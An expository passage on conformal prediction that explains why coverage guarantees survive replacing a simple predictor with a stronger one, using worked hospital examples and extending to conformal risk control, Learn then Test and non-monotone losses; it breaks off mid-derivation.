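# Conformal risk guarantees when a stronger predictor replaces a simpler one

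## Prediction sets, thresholds and the two meanings of calibration

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching an error rate to the output of a predictive model. Instead of one answer, it returns a set of answers that contains the true one with a probability the user picks beforehand, say 90%. It uses the outputs of an already trained model, the predictor, and some labelled examples that were not used in training. It requires no access to the predictor's inner workings and no theory of how the predictor goes wrong. *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025) gives the usual description, calling the method "model-agnostic" and saying that it "can be applied to any prediction model". If so, a guarantee obtained with a simple predictor should carry over to a stronger one. Whether it does depends on what else changes when the predictor changes.

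### The split conformal recipe

*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) illustrates the method with a patient who has one of four diseases, A, B, C or D. An ordinary classifier outputs one disease. A probabilistic classifier adds a probability, such as 75% for B, which helps only if it is right. A conformal procedure outputs a set such as {B, D}, and the doctor can then order a test that distinguishes B from D.

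Split conformal prediction, the version in general use, builds such a set in four steps.

1. Train a predictor on one batch of labelled patients. For any patient x it outputs a probability for each disease.
2. Take a second batch of n labelled patients, the calibration set, which nobody has used to train the predictor or to choose it among rivals. For each of them compute a nonconformity score s(x, y) at the true disease y. The score is a number that is larger the worse the answer y fits the input x; the simplest choice is one minus the probability that the predictor gave to y.
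3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Here α is the target level, the error rate that the user is willing to accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. The score at that position is the threshold.
4. For a new patient, compute the score of every candidate disease and return each disease whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 500 calibration patients and α = 0.1, the position is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, which rounds up to 451. The n + 1 in the formula counts the new patient along with the calibration patients. If the 451st smallest score is 0.85, a disease enters the set whenever the predictor gives it a probability of at least 0.15. A patient with probabilities 0.60 for B, 0.25 for D, 0.10 for A and 0.05 for C therefore gets the set {B, D}. With very few calibration patients, the position exceeds the number of scores. For n = 8 and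 α = 0.1, the position is 9 but there are only eight scores, so the procedure has to return all four diseases.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the same procedure for an image classifier and notes that the score may be any function of the input and the candidate answer.

### What the guarantee covers

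The recipe guarantees marginal coverage, meaning that the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1−α, averaged over the draw of the calibration set and the new input. If no two scores tie, coverage stays below 1−α + 1/(n+1), so with α = 0.1 and 500 calibration patients it lies between 90% and about 90.2%.

Marginal coverage is an average, so it can hide failures in part of the population. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of people are in group A and 10% in group B, and the prediction sets always contain the truth for group A and never for group B. Marginal coverage is exactly 90%, but the sets are useless for group B. Conditional coverage is the probability that the set contains the truth for a given input, group or class. The basic conformal method does not guarantee it, and no method can guarantee it for every individual input without further assumptions. Calibration-conditional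 coverage is the coverage that one particular calibration set gives on future inputs. An unlucky draw of 500 patients can put the threshold too low, and it stays too low for every later patient.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration examples and the new one is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that draws without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent. For example, if a hospital pulls 501 records at random from its archive and calibrates on 500 of them, the remaining record is exchangeable with the rest. Temperatures in time order are not exchangeable, because neighbouring readings resemble each other and swapping the January and July values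 would produce an unrealistic series. Statisticians call conformal prediction "distribution-free" because it assumes no particular form for the distribution, but it still makes an assumption about how the examples were collected.

Coverage alone is easy to achieve, since a procedure that returns all four diseases every time includes the true one in 100% of cases. Researchers therefore also compare methods by efficiency, which means how small the sets are at a given target level or, for a system that may decline to answer, how rarely it abstains. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) observes that the literature usually proves coverage but measures efficiency by experiment. The guarantee that holds for any predictor applies only to coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case, a score that is pure random noise. The guarantee still holds, but each set is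 a random selection of labels, large enough to include the true one at the target rate. With 1,000 possible labels and α = 0.1, that means about 900 labels per set.

### Three scores for classifiers

Much of the work on classifiers uses one of three scores, all of which start from the predictor's label probabilities.

LAC, short for "least ambiguous set-valued classifier", is the score from the recipe above, one minus the label's probability. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses it under the name THR. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) proved in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* that when the probabilities are the true ones, a single probability cut-off gives the smallest average set size of any rule with the same coverage. Some of those sets may be empty because no label reaches the cut-off.

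A single cut-off also treats easy and hard inputs alike. In *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) blamed this for poor conditional coverage. Their score, APS ("adaptive prediction sets"), ranks the labels from most to least probable and adds up the probabilities from the top label through the one being scored.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, APS sets were very large. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, traced this to the hundreds of improbable labels, whose order is mostly noise. If the true labels of some calibration images rank far down among these, the threshold has to rise far enough to include them. Their regularised version, RAPS, adds a penalty λ to the APS sum for every place by which a label's rank exceeds a chosen rank k. With one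 network and α = 0.1, APS sets held 19 labels on average and RAPS sets held 2.

For the patient above, with λ = 0.1 and k = 1, the scores come out as follows.

| Disease | Probability | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

Each column needs its own threshold, since 0.85 means something different on each scale. (The published forms of APS and RAPS also subtract a random share of the label's own probability, which smooths the jumps from one label to the next.)

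Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, ran all three scores on the same networks. For a 152-layer network that names the right ImageNet class 78.3% of the time, again with α = 0.1, the average set held 1.95 labels under LAC, 2.71 under RAPS and 6.34 under APS. Marginal coverage was within 0.1 percentage points of 90% for all three, but coverage of individual classes varied much more. In the 5% of classes whose coverage was furthest from 90%, the average gap was 23.1 points under LAC, 17.6 under RAPS and 16.0 under APS. Changing only the score therefore more than tripled the average set size and changed how the errors were distributed across classes, neither of which the marginal guarantee measures.

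### Two things called calibration

In most of machine learning, "calibration" has nothing to do with prediction sets. It means confidence calibration, the agreement between a predictor's stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, about 80 should be correct. The common yardstick is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins B₁, B₂, … by confidence, takes in each bin the gap between the share of correct answers (acc) and the average confidence (conf), and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the n predictions:

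ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

A low value is weaker evidence than it looks, because overconfident and underconfident predictions within one bin cancel out.

The most popular way to correct miscalibration is temperature scaling. Before a network produces probabilities, it computes one raw number per label, called a logit. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single constant T, which the user fits on held-out labelled data. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 moves them further apart. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

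The same experiments compare a simple predictor with a stronger one. LeNet, an older five-layer network, had an ECE of 4.85% on CIFAR-100 before any recalibration. The 110-layer network was more accurate but much more overconfident. When Guo and colleagues varied depth and width, they also found that larger networks made fewer errors but had worse confidence calibration. Language models can lose calibration too as developers improve them. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), they are somewhat well calibrated after pretraining, but both fine-tuning by reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning put that at risk. A user who switches to a stronger predictor may well get better answers with less reliable probabilities.

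It is easy to misjudge whether probability calibration matters for a conformal guarantee, because the two subjects share almost all their vocabulary. Mattei and Loureiro call the data for fitting the temperature a "calibration set", which is also the standard name for the data used to set a conformal threshold. Bellotti and Zhao call a conformal procedure "well-calibrated" when its sets are correct at the stated confidence level, whatever the underlying probabilities are. Dabah and Tirer needed both kinds of data in one experiment and called the conformal data the "CP set" to distinguish them.

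Temperature scaling changes the probabilities but doesn't guarantee an error rate for sets, while the conformal step leaves the probabilities as they are and computes a cut-off. Success at one doesn't ensure success at the other. Romano and colleagues obtain marginal coverage from a classifier's probabilities "regardless of whether they are well-calibrated". Conversely, a predictor that gives every patient the same probabilities, equal to the frequencies of the four diseases in the population, has perfect confidence calibration, but its LAC sets are identical for every patient and so give the doctor no information specific to any of them.

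### From full retraining to a detachable predictor

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed the conformal prediction framework between 1996 and 1999. Vovk had been a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, and Angelopoulos and Bates trace the nonconformity score to Kolmogorov's interest in how atypical one element of a sequence is. The original procedure, now known as full conformal prediction, retrains the predictor for every candidate answer to every new input, which is infeasible for a large network. In 2002 Vovk and Gammerman, with Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou, developed the split version, which trains the predictor only once. Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal predictor" in December 2003. Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and colleagues later popularized the method among statisticians in the United States, and *Conformal Prediction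 Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes an "explosion of interest" over roughly the last decade. By 2020 researchers were applying the method to deep image networks at ImageNet scale, and *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) uses it to provide guarantees for document summaries.

The split version also makes the predictor easy to replace. Suppose the hospital wants to replace its first disease classifier, which was simple and well calibrated, with a large network that makes fewer mistakes. To recompute the threshold, it runs the data from the 500 calibration patients through the new network, scores their true diseases, sorts the scores and takes the 451st. This requires no new labels, provided that those patients were not used to train or choose the network.

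The hospital can instead keep the old threshold of 0.85 and apply it to the new network's scores. People who say that the guarantee holds for any predictor rarely say which of these they mean. Angelopoulos and Bates's theorem, which holds "no matter what (possibly incorrect) model is used", concerns a threshold computed from the scores of the predictor in use. The old threshold was the 451st smallest of the old classifier's scores for 500 patients. Among the new network's scores for the same patients, 0.85 might rank 480th or 400th. If it ranked 400th, the sets would miss the true disease of 100 patients.

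## Why the predictor drops out of the proof

The new network may give every patient a different score from the old classifier's. If the hospital recomputes the threshold, the guarantee still holds, because its proof uses only the order of the scores, not their size.

### The rank argument

The calibration examples are (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and the new example is (xₙ₊₁, yₙ₊₁). The true answer yₙ₊₁ has not been observed, but the proof only needs it to exist.

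Once training is over, the predictor and the score together form a function s that turns any input and candidate answer into a number. The rest of the proof treats s as a constant. This is legitimate if the training data are independent of the calibration examples and the new one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it is enough for the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable given the training data, which is a slightly weaker condition. This holds, for instance, if the hospital shuffles one pool of records and splits it into training, calibration and test sets. The proof's only assumption about the predictor is that it was finalized without using the calibration examples or the new one. Training need not have gone well, so the proof also covers a network trained on patients from another continent, or one with random weights.

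Next, we apply s to all n + 1 examples to get the scores Sᵢ = s(xᵢ, yᵢ). Shuffling the examples shuffles the scores in the same way. Because the examples are exchangeable, shuffling them doesn't change their joint distribution, so it doesn't change the joint distribution of the scores either. Exchangeability is the proof's only assumption about the data. This step works for any predictor, as long as the same function scores every example.

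Now consider where the new score falls when all n + 1 scores are in order, supposing for the moment that no two are equal. Exchangeable scores are equally likely to come in any order, so the new one is equally likely to take each position:

P(Sₙ₊₁ has rank j) = 1/(n + 1), for j = 1, …, n + 1.

If we see the n + 1 scores but not which one belongs to the new example, each is equally likely to be the new one. The predictor strongly affects the values of the scores but not this probability, so it drops out of the proof.

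What remains is arithmetic. Let k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, so that the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score. The set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no higher than the threshold. That happens exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below Sₙ₊₁, in other words when its rank among all n + 1 scores is at most k. The probability of that is k/(n + 1). Rounding up adds less than 1 to (n + 1)(1 − α), and dividing by n + 1 gives both bounds:

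1 − α ≤ P(the set contains yₙ₊₁) = k/(n + 1) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

(If α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), the set contains every answer and coverage is 100%.)

For the hospital with 500 calibration patients, k/(n + 1) is 451/501, or 90.02%. The old classifier and the new network both have exactly this coverage, regardless of how well each predicts, provided that the hospital recomputes the threshold and neither produces tied scores.

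Ties loosen only the upper bound. If one breaks them at random, the new score's rank is uniform again, and whenever that rank is at most k the true answer is in the set. Coverage is therefore still at least 1 − α, but it can be much higher. To account for this, Angelopoulos and colleagues add to the upper bound the probability that the new score equals one of the others. For example, a classifier that gives every patient the population frequencies of the four diseases, say 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, produces only four different LAC scores at the true disease. With 500 calibration patients, the threshold is almost certainly the score of the third disease, so every patient gets the same three diseases and coverage is about 95%. Adding a tiny random number to each score removes the ties and restores the upper bound.

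### Nine patients and three predictors

Suppose the hospital also wants to predict how many days a patient will stay. The answer is now a number, so the usual score is the absolute error, the distance between the true and predicted stays. The prediction set is an interval, the prediction plus or minus the threshold.

With nine calibration patients and α = 0.1, the threshold's position among the sorted errors is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the threshold is the largest of the nine errors. (Nine is the smallest number of calibration patients that gives a finite interval at this level.) The largest error is 9 days for a simple predictor and 2 days for a strong one. A third, useless predictor outputs zero days for everybody, so its error for each patient is the length of the stay. Its largest error is 30 days, the longest stay among the nine.

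| Predictor | Prediction for the tenth patient | Largest of nine errors | Interval | Probability of covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 12 days | 9 | 3 to 21 days | 9/10 |
| Strong | 11 days | 2 | 9 to 13 days | 9/10 |
| Always zero | 0 days | 30 | 0 to 30 days | 9/10 |

(The last interval formally runs from −30 to 30, but no stay is negative.)

Each interval misses the tenth patient's stay only if that patient's error is the largest of the ten, which has probability exactly 1/10 by the rank argument. The strong predictor therefore gives the same protection as the simple one, with an interval less than a quarter as wide. The always-zero predictor also gives this protection, but its interval only means that the next patient will probably not stay longer than the longest of the last nine, which we could say without a predictor.

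The three predictors miss different patients. The one that always outputs zero makes its largest errors on the longest stays, so it misses only patients who stay unusually long. The strong predictor may be accurate for most long stays but miss a patient whose recovery changes unexpectedly. A hospital that replaces its predictor and recomputes the threshold therefore keeps the same rate of misses, but the misses may affect different patients.

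The 9/10, like any marginal coverage, is a probability over the draw of the calibration patients as well as the new patient. Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, explain that it is safe to offer 19 to 1 odds on a 95% prediction region before anyone has seen the data, but that one may want to withdraw the offer afterward. In classification, for example, the region is sometimes empty, and so plainly wrong. Likewise, once the hospital has computed a margin of ±2 days, the probability that it covers a new patient need not be 9/10.

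### Validity without efficiency

The example separates two properties that Shafer and Vovk call validity and efficiency. A 95% region is valid under exchangeability, they write, "no matter what nonconformity measure is used" to construct it. Its efficiency depends on the nonconformity measure and on the distribution of the examples. They recommend using any beliefs about the distribution to choose the measure, because the regions will be small if those beliefs are right and still valid, though possibly large, if they are wrong. The strategy is to get validity from weak assumptions first and then efficiency from stronger ones, and Shafer and Vovk trace it to the statistician John Tukey and others.

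Angelopoulos and Bates warn, for the same reason, that "the usefulness of the prediction sets is primarily determined by the score function". Almost everything the user knows about the problem, including the predictor, enters the procedure through the score. If the scores rank inputs correctly by the size of the predictor's error, easy inputs get small sets and hard ones get large sets.

Coverage depends only on the score of the true answer and its rank. The size of the set depends on how many wrong answers also score below the threshold, and the proof doesn't use their scores. When the hospital's new network gives true diseases higher probabilities, the LAC threshold falls and fewer wrong diseases enter the set, so all of the improvement is in efficiency.

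The upper bound limits excess coverage, so the method does not achieve validity by being far too cautious. A poor predictor still produces wide intervals. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, these are no wider than its errors require, but the bound itself does not limit width.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* derives the split between validity and efficiency from an older method, the permutation test. The test pairs a candidate answer with the new input and checks whether the resulting list of n + 1 examples still looks exchangeable. The answer stays in the prediction set unless the test rejects it. A permutation test keeps its error rate whatever statistic it uses, and the choice of statistic affects only its power, the chance of rejecting a list that is not exchangeable. The conformal score is the statistic, so a better score rejects more wrong answers.

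The same paper also shows that, among all methods that are valid for every exchangeable distribution, the one with the smallest sets on average is a conformal predictor whose score is 1/p(y|x), the inverse of the true conditional density of the answer given the input. For the four diseases, the density is the probability, and 1/p ranks the candidates in the same order as the LAC score 1 − p. The predictor plays no part in validity, but it largely determines how close the sets come to the optimum, because the true probabilities are unknown and the predictor has to estimate them.

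### Is "model-agnostic" a fair description?

The phrase is still standard. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* also uses it and describes coverage as holding "regardless of the underlying model".

Readers of a statistics blog argued over claims like this in August 2021. In *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, Jessica Hullman (2021) described learning of the method at a workshop and at first finding it almost too good to be true. The score seemed to need no formal properties, yet the usefulness of the result depended heavily on choosing the score well. Given that dependence, Hullman found the enthusiastic claims for the method a little strange.

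Anastasios Angelopoulos, replying in the comments, conceded more than the critics had asked. He stressed that the guarantee holds only on average, and he gave a valid but "totally useless" recipe, which returns every possible answer with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. The hospital could do this by rolling a ten-sided die, with no data and no predictor. He defended the method on the grounds that deep networks often perform very well but have no finite-sample guarantee, and their own uncertainty estimates can be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Conformal sets use whatever information those estimates contain. If the estimates contain none, the sets are uninformative but still contain the true answer at the stated rate, which he compared to an "insurance policy".

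Another commenter still objected that there are no "assumption free inferences". The claim applies only to new cases that resemble the calibration data, so somebody has to choose those data to suit the application. The commenter suggested that the method is free only of assumptions about the distribution's form. I think this objection is correct, and Angelopoulos did not really dispute it. Conformal prediction relies on the calibration data instead of assumptions about the predictor.

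Ben Recht later complained that researchers fixate on guarantees, which always concern coverage and never the width of the interval, as Hullman (2024) reports in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*. Hullman accepted the limitation but argued that the value of a set depends on the decision and on what would be used instead. A doctor might otherwise see a fixed number of top diagnoses with no guarantee, whereas a conformal set at least grows when the predictor is unsure. This defence assumes that the predictor's uncertainty is informative.

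It is therefore fair to call validity "model-agnostic", as long as each predictor gets its own threshold. The term is misleading if readers take it to mean that the size of the sets doesn't depend on the predictor, or that one can swap predictors in a running system without changing anything else.

### What "any predictor" leaves unsaid

Even for validity, "any predictor" is shorthand for any predictor used under these conditions:

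- The predictor and the score took their final form without the calibration examples or the new one. Choosing among several finished predictors by their results on the calibration set also breaks this condition.
- The calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable. The score gives no protection when they are not. Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, found application papers that describe the score as a measure of how strange a new patient is, as if it could detect a change in the data. The proof only compares it with other scores.
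- The same function scores all n + 1 examples, and the threshold comes from the calibration scores it produces. If a company updates a hosted model after the hospital has computed its threshold, the condition fails, even if the model's name stays the same.
- The procedure can score every possible answer. If a predictor lists only five diagnoses and the procedure considers no others, a sixth can never enter the set, however high the threshold.
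- The calibration labels are the true ones. *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* studies what happens when the predictor's own labels take their place. Under LAC the predicted label never scores higher than the true one, so the threshold can only stay the same or fall. The paper still obtains a coverage guarantee, but one that depends on the predictor's accuracy as well as on α.
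- Any randomness in the predictor affects the calibration examples and the new one in the same way.

The condition on randomness matters for language models, which can give different outputs for the same input. A fresh, independent random draw for each example is harmless because the draw can be counted as part of the example. Draws shared between examples can greatly reduce coverage. Sornwanee (2026), in *Full Conformal Prediction under Stochastic Non-Conformity Measure*, gives a small example that extends easily to the nine patients. Suppose all nine calibration scores equal one random number between 0 and 1, and the tenth score is a second, independent one. Each score has the same distribution, but the threshold is the first number and the second is below it only half the time, so the interval covers with probability 1/2 instead of 9/10.

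Sornwanee's main concern is full conformal prediction, where the predictor has to train on the new example along with the others. The predictor therefore can't be fixed in advance, and the standard proof instead requires training to give the same result whatever the order of the examples. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* shows that this symmetry is only a computational convenience. Without it, one can compare the new score with the scores from every ordering of the data, but for ten patients that means 3,628,800 orderings. For random training, four earlier papers had stated that it is enough for the trained predictor to have the same distribution whatever the order of the examples. Sornwanee constructs a case that meets this condition but has an error rate of one half when the target is one third. The guarantee does hold if, given any randomness the training runs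 share, the scores are independent of one another and their distributions do not depend on the order of the training examples. For instance, every run may start from the same random initial weights, provided that each then draws its own random order for going through the data.

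## From coverage to other risks

Coverage counts all failures equally, because a set either contains the true answer or does not. But many failures are a matter of degree. Suppose the hospital wants software that outlines tumours on scans. Missing half of a tumour is a much more serious mistake than missing 2%, and hardly any outline includes every pixel. A more useful guarantee would limit the average share of the tumour that the outline misses.

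*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the conformal step to guarantees of this kind. The user chooses a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is for a given case, and the procedure keeps its expected value, the risk, at or below α. Besides missed tumour pixels, the paper's examples include the share of objects in a photograph that a classifier leaves out, and the distance between the predicted and true categories in a category tree.

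### The rule and its proof

The outputs depend on a setting λ, and a larger λ makes them more cautious. In the tumour example, the software marks every pixel whose predicted tumour probability is at least 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5 it marks the pixels with a probability of 50% or more, and at λ = 1 it marks the whole scan.

The loss has to meet three conditions:

- It never rises as λ grows.
- It never exceeds a known number B.
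- At the largest λ, it is at most α for every case.

The missed share of a tumour meets all three with B = 1, whatever the predictor, because raising λ only adds pixels and at λ = 1 none are missing. (There is also a technical condition, continuity from the right, which rarely matters in practice.)

The hospital computes the average loss R̂(λ) over its n calibration scans and picks the smallest λ for which

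(n · R̂(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If no λ qualifies, the procedure uses the largest λ. The extra B stands for the new patient's loss, which is still unknown but cannot exceed B. With n = 99, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the calibration losses can sum to at most 9, because that sum plus B can be at most 10.

The proof that the new patient's expected loss is then at most 0.1 starts by pooling the 99 calibration scans with the new one. Let λ′ be the smallest setting at which the 100 losses sum to at most 10. The hospital cannot compute λ′ without the new patient's true tumour outline, but the proof requires only that λ′ exists.

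1. The hospital's λ is at least as large as λ′. At the hospital's setting the 99 losses sum to at most 9 and the new one adds at most 1, so the total is at most 10. (If no setting qualified, the hospital is using the largest λ anyway.)
2. The value of λ′ depends only on the pool, not on which scan is the new one. By exchangeability the new scan is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss at λ′ is the average over the pool, which is at most 10/100.
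3. Because the loss never rises with λ, the new scan's loss at the hospital's setting is no higher than at λ′.

None of these steps involves the quality of the predictor. Coverage is the special case in which the loss is 1 if the set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise. The losses then sum to at most 9 when at most 9 of the 99 true answers score above the threshold, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score, as in the split conformal recipe.

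### Two predictors with the same bound

Suppose the hospital tries λ in steps of 0.1 with a simple predictor and a strong one, and adds up the missed shares over the 99 calibration scans.

| λ | Sum of losses, simple predictor | Sum of losses, strong predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31.0 | 14.2 |
| 0.6 | 24.5 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 17.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.8 | 12.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum first falls to 9 or less at λ = 0.9 for the simple predictor and at λ = 0.6 for the strong one. With either predictor at its own λ, the expected missed share for a new patient is at most 10%. A λ chosen for one predictor may not give this bound for the other, because at λ = 0.6 the simple predictor missed about a quarter of the average tumour.

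The risk is also usually close to the bound. If the cases are independent, λ can take any value, and the losses have zero probability of jumping at any given λ, then the risk is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which is 8% here. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of polyps in the gut, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%.

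The strong predictor includes less healthy tissue in the outline, an improvement this loss does not measure. A weak predictor can meet its target and still include a lot of healthy tissue. In *Conformal Risk Training*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) point out that limiting the missed share of tumours in this way may produce a large false positive rate, because the predictor was not trained for the cautious setting. They therefore run the conformal step inside the training loop, so that the predictor learns to perform well at the λ this step selects.

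Some of the allowed risk also goes unused. In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, Bai and Ramdas (2026) give a method that uses more of it. The method is based on e-values, which are nonnegative statistics with an expected value of at most one. It computes the unused risk for every hypothetical sample of n + 1 cases and redistributes it among those cases. For every calibration set, the resulting λ is no more cautious than the original, and the guarantee is the same. On CIFAR-100, with 50 calibration images and a target risk of 15%, the average risk rose from 14.21% to 14.95%, and the average prediction set shrank from 10.77 labels to 8.92.

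### What an average can hide

An average missed share of 10% could mean that the software misses a tenth of every tumour or all of one tumour in ten. For users who care about complete misses, Yeh and colleagues extend the rule to tail risks such as conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst few percent of cases.

The misses may also fall mostly on hard cases. The same λ that leaves almost no risk on an easy scan can leave far more than 10% on a blurred one. *ReCIRC* (Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a second model, which estimates for each input how the expected loss falls as λ grows. The method uses these estimates to give each input its own λ, so that all inputs have about the same estimated risk. The conformal rule then sets only that common level. In all eight experiments, the method had the lowest risk in the worst-off group, although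 the outputs became larger in some applications and smaller in others. If the second model is poor, the risk is spread less evenly, but the bound on the average still holds because the proof does not depend on the accuracy of either model.

Like marginal coverage, the 10% is also an average over calibration sets, so an unusually easy set of scans can leave one hospital with too small a λ. (For plain coverage, the spread between calibration sets follows a Beta distribution.)

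Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, give a guarantee for the one threshold that the hospital has. The user picks a second number δ, say 0.1, and the risk on future cases is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. The method computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each λ, then takes the smallest λ such that the bound is below α at that value and at every larger one. It requires independent draws, not just exchangeable ones, but like the conformal step it works with any predictor.

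This stronger promise costs calibration data. The simplest confidence bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, applies to losses between 0 and 1 and adds a margin of

√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

to the average calibration loss. With δ = 0.1 and 99 scans, the margin is 0.108. That is already more than α = 0.1, so no λ could pass even if the outlines missed nothing on all 99 scans. With 1,000 scans the margin is 0.034, and the average calibration loss has to be below 0.066. Conformal risk control would accept an average of 0.099 on the same scans.

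Bates and colleagues present Hoeffding's bound mainly as an illustration and recommend sharper ones. When the loss can only be 0 or 1, the hospital can use exact binomial probabilities. If the true miss rate were 10%, five or fewer misses in 99 cases would occur about 6% of the time, and six or fewer about 12% of the time. The hospital may therefore accept up to five misses at δ = 0.1, compared with up to nine under conformal risk control. A hospital that calibrates once and then treats patients for years has good reason to want the stricter guarantee, if it has enough data.

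### Where the search for λ has to start

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) chooses a setting by testing, for each λ on a list, the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α. The calibration data give a p-value, which is small when losses as low as those observed would be unlikely under that hypothesis. The method certifies a setting if its p-value is at most δ, so the chance of wrongly certifying that setting is at most δ. The loss need not be monotone, and a setting can consist of several numbers.

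A long list of settings raises the chance of accepting a bad one, because each bad setting has its own chance of passing. Suppose the hospital starts with the least cautious λ and takes the first one that passes at δ = 0.1. If 20 bad settings come before the first good one and their tests are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes could be as high as 88%. Neighbouring settings give similar results on the same scans, so the real figure is lower, but δ is no longer an upper bound on it.

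One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which makes every test stricter by dividing δ by the number of settings. With 100 settings and 1,000 calibration scans, each test has to pass at 0.001 instead of 0.1, and under Hoeffding's inequality the highest acceptable average loss falls from 0.066 to 0.041.

The other remedy, fixed sequence testing, tests each setting at the full δ. The user orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, starts testing at the safe end and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad setting only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ, so later tests cannot add to the chance of an error. Any order chosen in advance is valid, but if a poor setting comes early, the search may stop before it reaches a useful one.

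Large outputs are safe if the loss counts what the output misses, and small ones are safe if it counts what the output wrongly includes. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) limits the share of bad recommendations, so the procedure starts with short lists and lengthens them until a test fails. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, limits invented statements with conformal risk control, because a single λ governs that loss. It uses fixed sequence testing for omissions, because there it has to choose from a two-dimensional grid of settings.

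Conformal risk control is consistent with this rule when the loss is monotone, even though its formula selects the smallest λ that qualifies. The average calibration loss never increases as λ grows, so a search from either end stops at the same λ.

### When a larger λ can make things worse

The missed share of a tumour is a monotone loss with any predictor, but for other losses, monotonicity depends on how well the predictor ranks its outputs. *IntroConformal* (2026) gives an example from models that describe images in words. A filter removes the claims with the lowest confidence, and the loss is the share of false claims among those that remain. If one of five remaining claims is false, the loss is 20%, and a stricter filter that removes a true claim raises it to 25%. With a perfect ranking, the filter would remove every false claim before any true one, and the loss would never rise.

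Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without monotonicity the rule's risk can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. Step 3 in the proof of the rule's original guarantee fails because a larger λ no longer ensures a smaller loss.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, worked out how the failure depends on the number of settings. In their example there are m bad settings and one safe one. At each bad setting a case has a loss of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other settings, and at the safe setting the loss is always 0. The rule takes the first setting that looks acceptable. If q is the probability that a given bad setting does, the expected loss on a new case is

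p · (1 − (1 − q)ᵐ).

With 99 calibration cases, a target of 10% and p = 0.2, a bad setting passes if it has at most nine losses, so q is about 0.27%. With 100 bad settings, the expected loss is 4.7%, well within the target. If the list grows to 1,000 bad settings and nothing else changes, at least one almost always passes, and the expected loss rises to 18.6%.

A simple way to handle losses that are not monotone in λ is to replace each loss with the largest value it takes at that λ or any larger one. The new loss is monotone, so the original guarantee applies, but a single high value at a large λ makes the new loss at least that high at every smaller λ. Two papers from 2026 use other methods.

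#### More calibration data

Aldirawi and colleagues leave the loss alone and measure the damage. Suppose that the cases are independent, that losses lie between 0 and B, and that the last of the m settings has an expected loss of at most α. Then the usual rule gives a risk of at most α + D(m, n), where

D(m, n) = B · √( ln(2m) / (2n) ) + B / ( 2 · √( 2n · ln(2m) ) ).

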